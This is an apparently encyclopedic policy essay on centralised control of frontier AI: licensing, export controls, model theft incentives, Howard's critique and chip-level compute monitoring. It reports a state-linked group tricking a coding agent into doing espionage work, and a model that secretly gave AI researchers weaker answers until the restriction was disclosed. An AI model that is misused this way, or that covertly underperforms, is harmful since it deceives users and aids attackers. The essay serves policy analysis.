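# Centralised control over frontier AI models: effects on leading labs, model theft and liberal freedoms

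## What centralised control over frontier models means

Centralised control over frontier AI models means that one or a few bodies decide who may build, hold or use the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These bodies may be companies, governments or international organisations. A small number of firms in the United States and China make these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who favour control cite the harm such a system could do in the wrong hands. Critics argue that control would protect the leading companies, reward whoever steals a model, and give the controllers powers that are hard to reconcile with a free society. Much of the dispute stems from the fact that a trained model is a file, which can be copied.

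### Weights and access

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the program does its tasks well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open release, explains that the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs next to nothing, and running the model costs far less than training it.

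The same survey lists seven levels at which a company can open a model to outsiders. At the first, nobody outside the company can use the model. The second offers a chat application, the third an interface through which other software can send requests, and the fourth an interface that also lets customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further for their own purposes. At the fifth, anyone can download the weights, and the last two add the training code and data. The main dividing line is whether outsiders can download the weights. At the first four levels, access is restricted because the model stays on the operator's machines, where the operator can set limits and turn people away. Models at the last three levels are open-weight.

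Full access is slightly broader than open weights. Anyone who holds the weights has it, but so does a trusted customer whom the operator exempts from the restrictions on public use. The operator can withdraw the customer's access at any time, but not the access of someone who holds the weights.

Nobody can withdraw a model once others have downloaded it. A host can monitor how people use a model, cap their requests, cut off an abuser, repair a safeguard or shut the model down, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the host has none of these controls over a downloaded copy. The new holder can remove the safety training, shrink the model to run on cheaper machines and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge. Sites that offer models for download can delete a listing, which deters many casual users but doesn't affect copies that people have already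 saved. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open release "one-directional" because a company can publish a private model later but cannot make a public one private. They work for the safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which itself publishes models. They add that the largest models take so much computing power and skill to run and retrain that the risk of misuse at the frontier lies mostly with well-resourced groups.

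Capabilities also leak through restricted access, though more slowly. A user can collect a model's answers and train another model on them. This technique, known as distillation, can reproduce some of the original model's ability without access to its weights.

### What control is for

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) names four dangers: models that could help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, produce persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, mount catastrophic cyberattacks, or deceive people in order to escape their control. These were forecasts in 2023, but the cyber danger has since become partly real. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recount how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked the company's coding agent in 2025 into doing an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work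 in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Restricted access to the model did not stop the attackers, but Anthropic did detect the campaign, whereas the publisher of a downloadable model could not have seen how it was being used. The case against open release is weaker for other dangers. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list because they find no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than private release does.

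### From central access to licensing

The idea of keeping a model and renting out access to it predates today's chatbots. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) called it "central access licensing". Customers would use a capability on remote data centres, while the provider would keep the underlying code and forbid abuse in its terms of service. The provider could also limit the speed of use, perhaps enough to make mass email fraud unprofitable.

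Brundage and colleagues proposed central access as a subject for research and acknowledged its weaknesses. Users might extract the technology through their queries. Honest researchers, as well as criminals, would lose access to the code. The organisations running the service might abuse it themselves, and some people at the workshop thought concentrated power was the biggest threat from AI. Brundage and colleagues also asked whether outsiders would lag too far behind to build the same thing independently. If outsiders can catch up quickly, central access will only delay them.

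*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) treats a model as both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Publishing a model gives people both, while a hosted service gives them only the tool. Shevlane's design separates two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to get around the use controls, which would otherwise be worth little.

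Shevlane argues that publishing slightly less is no substitute for centralised control, because no partial disclosure allows only the good uses. He gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried about its offensive output, so they released the model without the final code needed to generate text. Users who found replacement code online could use the model fully, and the rest could not use it at all.

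Shevlane also gave two replies to the objection that such a system centralises power. The first is that a government or an independent body could decide who gets access, instead of the developer. The second is that open release distributes less power than people suppose, because it lets each person use the model but gives them no say over how others use it. The wide availability of handcuffs, for example, has not spread the power to arrest people. Those who already have legal authority, money and data may gain the most from open release.

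The handcuffs example is a fair objection to the assumption that openness means equality, though Shevlane admits that the matter needs much more discussion. The other reply, that the decision can be taken away from the company, seems weaker because it transfers the power to whoever takes over the decision instead of dispersing it. A freedom that nobody can revoke is also most valuable to people who distrust whoever would otherwise be able to revoke it.

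Anderljung and 23 colleagues, some of them then at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed extending the idea from company practice into law. They point to three problems: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, even after release; determined users get round safeguards; and models spread fast through publication, imitation or theft. They argue that rules applying only where people use a model, such as in a hospital or a power station, therefore come too late. They want experts, companies and civil society to write safety standards, and regulators to monitor developers through registration, reporting, audits and whistleblower protection.

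The paper describes three increasingly strict ways to secure compliance, which are voluntary certification, a supervisory authority that can issue fines, and licensing, which forbids an activity without prior permission. A licence could be required for wide release, as with medicines. It could also be required for development, as with the American programme that registers holders of dangerous pathogens, because a thief could steal a model, or the company could use it internally, before release. To hold a development licence, a firm might have to show adequate security against theft and assess the risks before each training run. The paper suggests initially identifying the models concerned by the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold estimated at perhaps 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

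Anderljung and colleagues would license only the highest-risk activities, and they thought that licensing the models of 2023 might impose excessive burdens. They warn that a regulator without enough expertise invites regulatory capture, in which the industry bends the regulator's decisions towards its own interests. They also concede that even competent regulation can strengthen incumbents, and they suggest subsidies for small firms and waiting periods for officials who leave to work for the companies they regulated. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom they thank for comments, publicly attacked the whole approach the same year. He agrees with them that the danger to competition is real, but they disagree about whether good design can contain it.

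### Five forms of control

Proposals now run from a company's terms of service to a treaty. In order of reach:

| Form | Who decides | What it controls | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab limits its own model | The company | Use, and possession of the weights | Accounts, monitoring, contract terms, refusal of service |
| Government licensing | A national regulator | Release, and perhaps development | Permits, inspections, fines, loss of the permit |
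| Export control | A government department | Possession or use by foreigners | A licence before any transfer, legal penalties |
| One national project | A government, alone or with companies | Development | A single authorised developer, with rivals absorbed or shut out |
| An international body | Member states jointly | Development, research and advanced chips | Inspection, sanctions, in some plans a shared off-switch |

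The limits a lab sets on access to its models apply only to that lab. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a handful of partners through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar scheme, Daybreak. The companies chose who got access until the US administration began to dictate the lists, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

Licensing applies to every developer in a country but can still allow several of them to compete. Its effects depend heavily on the licence conditions. For instance, Anderljung and colleagues want developers to be able to withdraw a deployed model at short notice. No publisher of open weights could meet that condition, so a licence that included it would effectively ban open release of the models it covered.

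Export controls restrict access to a model by nationality, regardless of what a person intends to do with it. Nationality can be hard to check in practice. In June 2026, the United States required licences for any foreign person's use of two Anthropic models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone.

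In a single national project, sometimes described as a Manhattan Project for AI, only one organisation would carry out pre-training, the first and most computation-heavy stage of making a model. This is much more drastic than strict licensing, and a country with four licensed labs is not centralised in this sense. The research group Forethought considered the idea for Western countries in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work). It guessed that centralising is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

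International plans mostly aim to stop or slow development, and would restrict present use much less. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict research that advances the frontier, enforced at first through diplomacy and economic sanctions. As *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) reads it, companies could keep serving their existing models while a technical body with staff from the signatory states checked compliance. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a stronger version, in which states would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Most of these plans would eventually lift their restrictions, for example once safety research has a record of success over many years. Other plans would have countries build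 the technology jointly. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours this approach, but lists bureaucracy and concentrated power among its doubts.

An argument against one form of centralised control may not apply to another. For example, Forethought's worry about a single developer does not apply to a rule under which five licensed developers compete.

### Three claims and what would test them

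Critics of control make three claims that people often confuse, though any of them could be true without the others. Kristian Stout makes two of them in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, warning that even a voluntary federal review could favour incumbents and give future administrations too much leverage over developers.

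The first claim is that control entrenches incumbents. It would be supported by evidence that newcomers gave up because of compliance costs, or that leading labs lobbied for rules that weigh more heavily on their rivals. If new firms kept reaching the frontier after a rule took effect, that would count against it. A large market share proves little either way, because training at the frontier costs more than most firms can raise even without a licensing requirement. The effect of control is how much more concentrated the market became than it would have been otherwise.

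The claim that control favours thieves concerns their advantage over defenders. A thief can do about as much with stolen weights as he could if the same weights were published. But if law-abiding people have only the limited version, the thief has capabilities that the people defending against him lack, whereas under open release both can download the full model. Thefts that gave attackers a long lead over defenders would support the claim. It would be weaker if public models caught up within months, if defenders got early access, or if licence conditions made the labs harder to rob. The comparison also has to count attackers who could download a model but couldn't steal one, because open release helps them more than restriction does.

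Illiberal effects are losses of free speech, privacy, equal treatment, due process or checks on power. Secret criteria, refusals without reasons or appeal, and access withdrawn from a government's critics would be evidence of them. Published rules would be evidence against them, as would a controller that obeyed courts when they overruled it. Leaving control with private labs has faults too, since they already monitor their users and cut some of them off, and a company need not offer the hearing that a public authority may owe.

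Applying any of the three tests requires an assumption about what the world would look like without control, and people disagree about that. Labs also keep their weights private for commercial reasons, so repealing every licence would leave much access restricted, with the companies in charge of it, whereas critics of licensing often picture strong weights circulating freely. The outcome also depends on what other countries release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a Chinese company that, despite export restrictions on hardware, released an open model which it said rivalled the leading private ones. The paper concludes that restricting open models alone may reduce governments' visibility without a matching fall in risk.

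The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. By that measure, withholding a model achieves little if an equally strong one is already free to download. But the report acknowledges that small increases can add up, so each release in a long series might look harmless compared with the one before while the total risk grows.

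## Theory: how restricted access could favour labs and thieves

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023), a cofounder of the non-profit research group fast.ai, combined the claims about incumbents and thieves into a single argument in response to the licensing proposal of Anderljung and colleagues. They had let him read their paper before publication, and one of them, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen his criticism. By "dislightenment" Howard means abandoning the Enlightenment belief that a society is safer when everyone has education, the vote and technology, and returning to the older practice of letting only a few people hold dangerous tools.

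The argument concerns a world in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. If progress stalls first, Howard concedes, licensing would at worst be unnecessary and bring some regulatory capture of a fairly valuable market, which he thinks people could live with. If progress continues, he thinks licensing could wreck the society that its supporters want to protect. His reasoning has five steps:

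1. Nobody can make a general-purpose model safe for every use.
2. A regulator that insists on safety will therefore allow the public only a narrow service, while the companies behind it keep the full model.
3. Full access is worth far more than the service.
4. Those without full access will train their own model, steal one, or seek office in the companies and government departments that hold one.
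5. Insiders will use the model to build the next one, so their lead will grow.

He concludes that the best models would end up with whoever is rich enough to train them or unscrupulous enough to steal them. Such groups might become more powerful than any state, and he writes that large differences in power have historically led to violence and the subservience of whole societies.

Howard argues that general-purpose models will always be open to misuse and that insiders will use them to build better ones. He mostly assumes that full access is worth far more than access through a service and that people who try to steal a model will often succeed, and he doesn't estimate the difference in value or the rate of success.

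### From a general-purpose model to a narrow service

Howard compares a model to a computer or a pen. No manufacturer can build a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat, and he thinks model developers can't rule out misuse either. The argument is strongest for downloadable models, because anyone could retrain them. Even one identical to an approved private service couldn't offer the same guarantees.

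Anderljung and colleagues accept much of this. In their example, the same copywriting ability serves a firm's internal communications and a propagandist, and a developer can't tell from the model alone which of them will use it. But they don't demand a model that is safe for every use. They sketch four grades of risk:

- A model with no severe risk would face no extra restrictions.
- If the assessment was inconclusive, the developer might keep the weights from high-risk recipients and monitor the model for perhaps twelve months.
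- A model with some severe risks and some safe uses would go out with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers.
- If nobody could reduce the severe risks with enough confidence, the developer would withhold the model and consider deleting it.

A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions belongs in the lowest grade, while an assistant that can help create vaccines but also predict which pathogens would escape them needs safeguards.

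Howard is therefore criticising a stricter rule than the one proposed. This only partly answers his objection, because he is writing about a future with extremely powerful AI. The best models would then presumably fall in the upper grades, where the public can use models only as a service or not at all.

Howard's alternative is to regulate use. People who did harm would be liable for it, firms would disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments would secure equipment that a criminal might need, such as benchtop DNA printers. He suggests that AI could help find the weak points, since an AI must be able to identify a weakness to exploit it.

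Finding a weakness can be much quicker than fixing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, and that patching them became the bottleneck. If Anthropic had published the weights on the first day, attackers could have searched for the same flaws before anyone had repaired them. This supports delaying the release of weights, though not restricting it permanently. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues drew a similar comparison with security researchers, who keep a flaw quiet until the affected company has had time to fix it.

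The effect also depends on how narrow the service has to be. Howard had ChatGPT in mind, and he noted that in July 2023 companies offered fine-tuning only on older, weaker models. Shevlane had already described a much wider service. The operator could fine-tune a model for a customer after vetting the change. A researcher could submit a program that examines the model's inner workings and receive the results without seeing the weights. A central hub could host models from many developers, with its own experts deciding who may do what. Outsiders would then have much less reason to want the weights, although they would still need someone's permission.

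### What full access is worth

Anyone who has a model's weights can study its internal activity and fine-tune it without permission. Howard infers from this that the full model is "vastly more powerful" than any safe service based on it. He also cites research in which fine-tuned models solved hard problems with far fewer parameters (adjustable numbers) than general-purpose models have. That finding partly weakens his argument, because it suggests outsiders can do a lot with small models they are free to modify.

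Running the largest models also takes so much computing power that most people would probably get more from a good online service than from their own copy of the model. But a government, a large company or a well-funded criminal group could make use of a copy.

The size of the gap depends on what the operator withholds. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it limited the model's help with building frontier language models, including the design of chips and large-scale training systems. In the system card, which describes the model's safety measures, Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026).

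Nearly all users therefore lost nothing from this restriction, though Fable 5 had other safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. But a firm trying to build a rival lost help with the work that might have let it catch up. Averaging over all users would make full access seem to have little value and hide how much it is worth to competitors, who matter most for Howard's claim about labs.

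### Training a rival model

The lawful way for an organisation with money to get full access is to train its own model. Howard put the cost at about $100 million, which he thought the world's two thousand largest companies and most governments could afford. In a footnote, he considered much higher costs, citing the start-up Inflection, which had raised $1.3 billion and planned to spend most of it on chips. He thought hundreds of companies could still pay that much, but said that if they couldn't, theft would be the only way left to compete.

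This is hard to reconcile with Howard's claim that a few companies would dominate. If hundreds of firms can afford to train a frontier model, licensing entrenches the leaders only if the regulator refuses licences or makes them too burdensome to get. If hardly any can afford it, a few firms will dominate even without licensing. Howard acknowledges that large firms have other advantages. Google, for instance, has its own chips and data centres, more data than anyone else, and users who generate still more. Training a leading model has also become more expensive since he wrote, and now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

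Anderljung and colleagues also rely on high training costs, because a regulator can watch a handful of developers but not millions. If training became cheap, they say, governments might need to put more effort into regulating use and defending against misuse, which is close to what Howard already wants. Licensing would therefore add most to concentration at intermediate training costs, when many firms could afford to train a frontier model but few could get permission. How much compliance costs deter newcomers is an empirical question, and older licensed industries have a longer record to study.

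Howard also expects people to get round any limit on computing power by pooling their home machines, since the chips that run video games can also train models. Volunteers have done something similar for science in projects such as Folding@Home. He concludes that no limit would work without surveillance of private computers. He admits that organising volunteers on that scale would be difficult. Training a model would also be harder to spread across home machines than Folding@Home's work, because Folding@Home could give each volunteer a separate task, while machines that train one model together have to keep exchanging updates.

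### Seeking office

Howard thinks people who can't get the weights can instead seek power through senior positions at the labs or in the departments that regulate them. He thinks labs with good intentions will end up controlled by people who are expert at chasing profit. A licensing board that decided who could build the best models might become the most powerful group in the world.

Anderljung and colleagues offer several safeguards besides the subsidies and waiting periods in their licensing plan. They would involve many interest groups in rule-making, draw on independent experts, rotate officials between posts, give authorities the power to stop abuses of market dominance, and support wide public access to low-risk AI. They mostly leave the details to future work. The safeguards also address only part of the problem, because a competition authority can stop a lab from overcharging or shutting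 out a customer, but the lab would still have the full model while the customer had only the service.

Howard goes too far when he says that he had never seen anyone mention the danger of unequal access to full models. Anderljung and colleagues list the centralisation of power, abuse by governments and regulatory capture among the possible ill effects of their own plan. Brundage and colleagues had raised the issue of concentrated power in 2018, in a paper that Howard praises for its humility. Howard's argument that restriction itself raises the reward for theft is more original. Anderljung and colleagues expect thieves to become more determined as models become more valuable, but they don't consider whether limiting public access would add to the incentive.

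Howard calls for giving everyone the full power of AI, but Shevlane also points out that open release lets people use a model without giving them a say over how others use it. Shevlane adds that an operator could refuse service to a government that wanted AI for political repression. That is a real advantage, but the operator would have to be strong enough to refuse a government, and critics of control have reason to worry about that much power.

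### When theft pays: an illustration

Howard points out that blackmail, bribery and deception are proven ways to get at data, and Anderljung and colleagues take theft seriously enough to suggest making security a condition of a licence. Some invented numbers help show where the two sides disagree.

Let the newest full model be worth 100 to whoever holds it, and let an attempted theft cost 3. Suppose the thief wants an advantage over everyone else, so that a successful theft gains him 100 minus the value of what the public already has. If *p* is his chance of success and *v* is the value of what the public has, theft is worth trying when

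*p* × (100 − *v*) > 3.

Suppose the newest private model is worth 100 to a thief and trying to steal it costs 3. Under open release, the best downloadable model is slightly behind the private one and is worth 90. An attempt with a 20 per cent chance of success then gains 2 on average, which is less than it costs. Under control, the public has a service worth 40. The same attempt then gains 12 on average, and theft is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 5 per cent.

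| | Open release | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Value of what the public has | 90 | 40 |
| Gain from a successful theft | 10 | 60 |
| Chance of success above which theft pays | 30% | 5% |
| Average gain at a 20% chance of success | 2 | 12 |
| What an adversary holds on average at that chance | 90 | 52 |

The last row shows the defenders' reply. Under open release, an adversary has no need to steal because he can download a model worth 90 for free. Under control, he attempts the theft, succeeds one time in five and otherwise uses the public service, so he ends up with 52 on average. Control therefore increases a successful thief's lead over the public from 10 to 60, but reduces what adversaries hold on average from 90 to 52. In this example, Howard is right about the incentive to steal, and his opponents are right that open release leaves adversaries better equipped.

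The type of harm determines whether a model's absolute capability or its lead over other models matters more. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs a certain level of ability, whether or not others have it too, so the main concern is how capable his model is. A company that wants to beat its rivals gains from having a better model than they do, so its lead matters more.

*Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), a talk, describes a similar split. People who fear anarchy, where small groups do enormous damage, tend to want central control, while people who fear concentrated power, where a few people control AI, tend to want openness. The speaker finds both fears reasonable and argues that regulation needs much stronger checks and balances than an agency with a veto over releases would provide.

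The average that favours control depends on thieves keeping stolen copies to themselves. If every successful thief passed the model on to all the other adversaries, one success would supply them all. After eight independent attempts, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, adversaries would again hold almost 90 on average, and a ninth attempt would take them past 90. In that case, each theft has to be difficult and the total number of attempts has to stay small.

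However, a thief who wants a lead has no reason to share his copy, because he would lose that lead if copies reached the general public. Howard's list of the "haves" under licensing ranges from governments and organised crime to people who download stolen weights from hidden websites or get a copy from a relative. As that list grows, the result looks less like a small group with overwhelming power and more like open release that excludes law-abiding people, which is bad in a different way.

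The incentive also changes with the details of the policy:

- If better security cut the chance of success to 4 per cent, theft would no longer pay even under control.
- If the public service improved from 40 to 70, theft would need a chance above 10 per cent.
- If the gain of 60 assumes a year's lead, but public models caught up after three months, the gain would shrink to about 15 and theft would need a chance above 20 per cent.

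Howard does not consider that people who lack full access might wait for other developers to catch up. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly matched or beat a newly announced result within one or two years, and sometimes sooner. DeepMind seems to have had a better language model than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

A licensing law could therefore raise the reward for theft and still reduce the number of thefts, if it made the labs secure enough. If it restricted public access without improving security, it would have the effect Howard fears.

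He responds to the objection that open release is a free gift to adversaries by arguing that most people are not "Bad Guys". The world's security and biology experts would also have the full model, and he expects their numbers and variety to make everyone safer. He points to open-source software, which runs most of the web. That example can't settle the question, because it doesn't show how much good defenders do with the tools they have. Anderljung and colleagues treat the balance between attack and defence as an open question, and it probably differs by field. Extra defenders help a great deal with software, because one programmer can fix a flaw and send the repair to millions of machines. They may help much less against a pathogen, since one successful attacker could be enough.

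### Insiders and the next model

Howard's 2023 prediction that labs would use their models to build better ones has held up better than the rest of his argument. His examples were modest. Google had used AI to save energy in its data centres and to improve the design of neural networks, and researchers were using the outputs of one model to train another.

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company tests each new model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that real training speeds up far less, and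 says people still choose the goals. When it polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

The date of the poll matters for the argument about insiders. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Mythos in April and released Fable 5, the first model of that class for the general public, on 9 June. Anthropic's researchers had therefore been working with a model of that class for at least ten weeks before the public could use one.

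Anthropic now presents this advantage to investors as a strength. In a video made in November 2026 for its sale of shares, which Willison transcribed, cofounder Tom Brown describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that let the company train an equally capable model with less computing power. A fourfold multiplier, for example, cuts the computing power needed from 100 units to 25. Brown says that these gains build on one another and are hard for competitors to replicate, and he expects Claude to find them by itself in future. This is the mechanism that Howard described, although a company selling shares has an obvious reason to make such claims.

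These developments support his prediction better than his case against licensing, because they happened without a licensing law. Anthropic chose to hold Mythos back, and its terms of service forbid customers to use its models to build competing ones, which it calls a standard restriction in the industry. Several labs can also benefit from their own models at the same time. In a chart from OpenAI that Willison reproduces, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. That points to a growing gap between a few labs and everyone else, but doesn't show that a single lab will pull away.

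Publishing the weights would only partly close the gap between leading labs and outsiders. Anthropic expects that if AI systems ever design their successors unaided, the pace of progress will depend on the supply of computing power. An outsider with a copy of the model and a few machines would still fall behind a company with its own data centres. A licence could widen the gap by keeping out rivals that do have the machines, or narrow it by requiring the leading labs to give outsiders early access.

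### "We have time"

Howard advised governments not to hurry. "We have time," he wrote, citing an analysis by Ted Sanders of OpenAI and Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drug company GSK. They put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 at less than 1 per cent.

That forecast is out of date, and a government can no longer reasonably plan on a chance of less than 1 per cent. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 its best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later it had a model that could complete tasks that take twelve hours. It says that AI able to design its own successor is not inevitable but could arrive before most institutions are ready.

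The forecast that extremely powerful AI is a long way off never fitted the rest of Howard's case well. He opposes licensing because of what would happen if AI became that powerful, yet he recommends patience because of the forecast. Both positions could be right, since a bad law can last for decades, but he wanted to use the intervening years to learn how society responds to the technology. Fast progress would weaken his advice to wait, because there would be less time to learn before governments have to decide. It would also make his warning about the labs more urgent, because insiders would have a larger advantage.

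### Howard's proposal of June 2026

When Anthropic released Fable 5, Howard applied his argument to the company. The system card had disclosed that the limits on help with frontier AI research would be invisible, so a researcher who triggered them would get less effective answers without being told why. Howard objected in a thread on X, which Willison (2026) quoted on 10 June. He proposed that whichever lab has the top-ranked model should stop using it for frontier AI research but give "everyone else" access. The frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", he wrote, and the world would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. Anthropic was doing the opposite, using its best model for its own research while hindering others who tried the same.

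Howard added that he doesn't want to slow the use of AI to improve AI, and would rather open it to as many people as possible. His point was that, to be consistent, a lab that calls for a slowdown and has the best model should prevent its own staff from using that model to improve AI.

The proposal wouldn't necessarily stop the frontier from advancing. If the leading lab holds back while its closest rivals use its model in their research, one of them may well build a better model. The restriction would then pass to the new leader, and the former leader could use the new model to catch up. The rule would handicap whichever lab is in front. It might slow progress somewhat, but its main effect would be to keep the labs closer together, which is what Howard wants.

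It would also be hard to enforce. A lab could avoid the top rank by keeping its best model secret, which would leave outsiders with no access to it at all. Someone would have to check which models the staff used internally. Anthropic argues that a meaningful pause needs several leading labs in different countries to stop together, with each able to verify that the others have stopped. It says a pause by one lab alone would mainly change who is in front. The company expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which is its best answer to the charge of inconsistency.

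Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic apologised within days and made the limits visible. Flagged requests would now go openly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and software developers would receive a reason for any refusal. Anthropic kept the limits themselves, citing its terms of service and national security. It said, for example, that it didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the openness but thought the company should have dropped these refusals altogether.

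In the thread, Howard asked for access but didn't say that Anthropic should publish the weights. A lab could in principle host its best model on its own servers and let rivals use it for AI research, while still refusing to help with weapons or cyberattacks. A rival with this access would have less to gain by stealing the model. But "everyone else" includes the foreign competitors Anthropic wants to exclude, and they would still have an incentive to steal it unless they got access too.

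## Theory: how control could weaken liberal government

Howard sees dangers in licensing besides theft. A government that forbids unlicensed training has to find out who is doing it, and he thinks that would take "global surveillance of all computers". The government also has to decide whom to trust with the best models. If it trusts only one developer, there may be nobody left with the skill and independence to check what that developer does.

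### What inspectors would watch

Howard's main evidence about surveillance comes from Yonadav Shavit. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, sets out a system for checking how companies and governments train large models. (Chinchilla was a language model made by DeepMind.) From outside, a data centre that is training a model for hospitals looks the same as one that is training a model for criminals, because only the code and data differ. Shavit would therefore have the chips keep evidence of what they did:

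1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and computes a short fingerprint of it, which an inspector can read later. The random timing stops the owner from swapping in a harmless model just beforehand.
2. The owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. For each fingerprint, the owner has to produce a record that would lead to those weights.
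3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards. Inspectors examine a random sample to confirm that the owner still has them and hasn't tampered with them.

The inspectors wouldn't see a company's data or weights directly, although some of the methods for this are still open research problems.

The number of inspections depends on the size of the run. Suppose an owner has 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and secretly uses about 4,000 of them for a year, which is enough for a run of roughly 10²⁶ operations. A chip picked at random then has a chance *q* of just under 4 per cent of holding evidence, and the chance that *n* inspections find at least one such chip is

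1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

Sixty inspections a year bring this to about 90 per cent. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would need only ten of the 100,000 chips, so inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 chips for the same chance of success. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could catch runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, assuming ten million chips and a thousand inspections per inspector each year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

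This makes the system workable only for very large training runs. Shavit sees this as partly an advantage, because it limits what an authoritarian government could do with the system. He excludes personal computers entirely.

His warning about personal computers is about preventing misuse of AI models, rather than overseeing frontier training. He points out that small models can do serious harm, and that people can copy a large model's weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. Using the hardware to enforce rules against every such misuse would mean policing what citizens do on their own machines, which he calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". He therefore concentrates on how the most dangerous models are made. Howard quotes the warning as if it applied to frontier training, arguing that people could train a large model by connecting their home computers.

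I think Howard misapplies the quotation, but part of his worry survives.

A government that has declared a model too dangerous for the public will want to recover the copies if the weights leak. The inspectors Shavit proposes couldn't help, because running a copy leaves no trace in a training log. The government would have to accept the leak or search private machines. Enforcement of rules on possession may therefore extend beyond data centres, where enforcement of rules on training can stop.

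The danger of giving controls to a government that might abuse them also depends on the design of the hardware, and a power to stop computations is much more dangerous than a power to inspect logs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty mechanisms, some of which do much more than keep a log. In one proposal, thousands of tiny circuits on each chip would count down a "usage allowance" that the owner has to renew. They would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. A log gives an inspector evidence after the event, but an official who issues allowances could stop a computation just by not renewing one.

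The least intrusive tools are also the most ready to use. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer rents and for how long. Ansari describes a proposal for them to issue warnings as a customer's total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

### How long monitoring can stop there

The defenders' reply to Howard depends on frontier training staying large and easy to spot. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) states this assumption. Belfield expects regulators to deal with five to ten of the world's biggest companies, and estimates that a training run in 2030 could draw five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. He says his proposals would be much less compelling if scaling stopped working or if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

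Developers are learning to train models without putting all the hardware in one place. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two cases that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one developer splits a run across several computing clusters. In decentralised training, a community of volunteers contributes the machines. Both make training harder to detect and shut down, though Kryś, Sharma and Egan think export controls on chips would still matter. They also say decentralised training could reduce harmful concentrations of power, a benefit that critics of control would welcome.

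Howard's pooled home computers would be a form of decentralised training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that such training is growing about twentyfold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that its developers are unlikely to gather enough computing power to train a frontier model this decade. On that estimate, a regulator concerned only with frontier models would not need to restrict home computers until about 2030.

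A regulator who wants to keep a particular ability out of circulation has less time, because as algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach the same ability and inspectors have to look for smaller runs. In Shavit's figures for an owner with 100,000 chips, catching a run of about 10²⁶ operations takes 60 inspections a year, and catching one of about 10²⁵ takes 771. The regulator can keep its threshold high and let abilities it once blocked spread, or lower it and inspect more and more people. If surveillance extends from data centres towards private machines, it will most likely be because regulators lowered the threshold.

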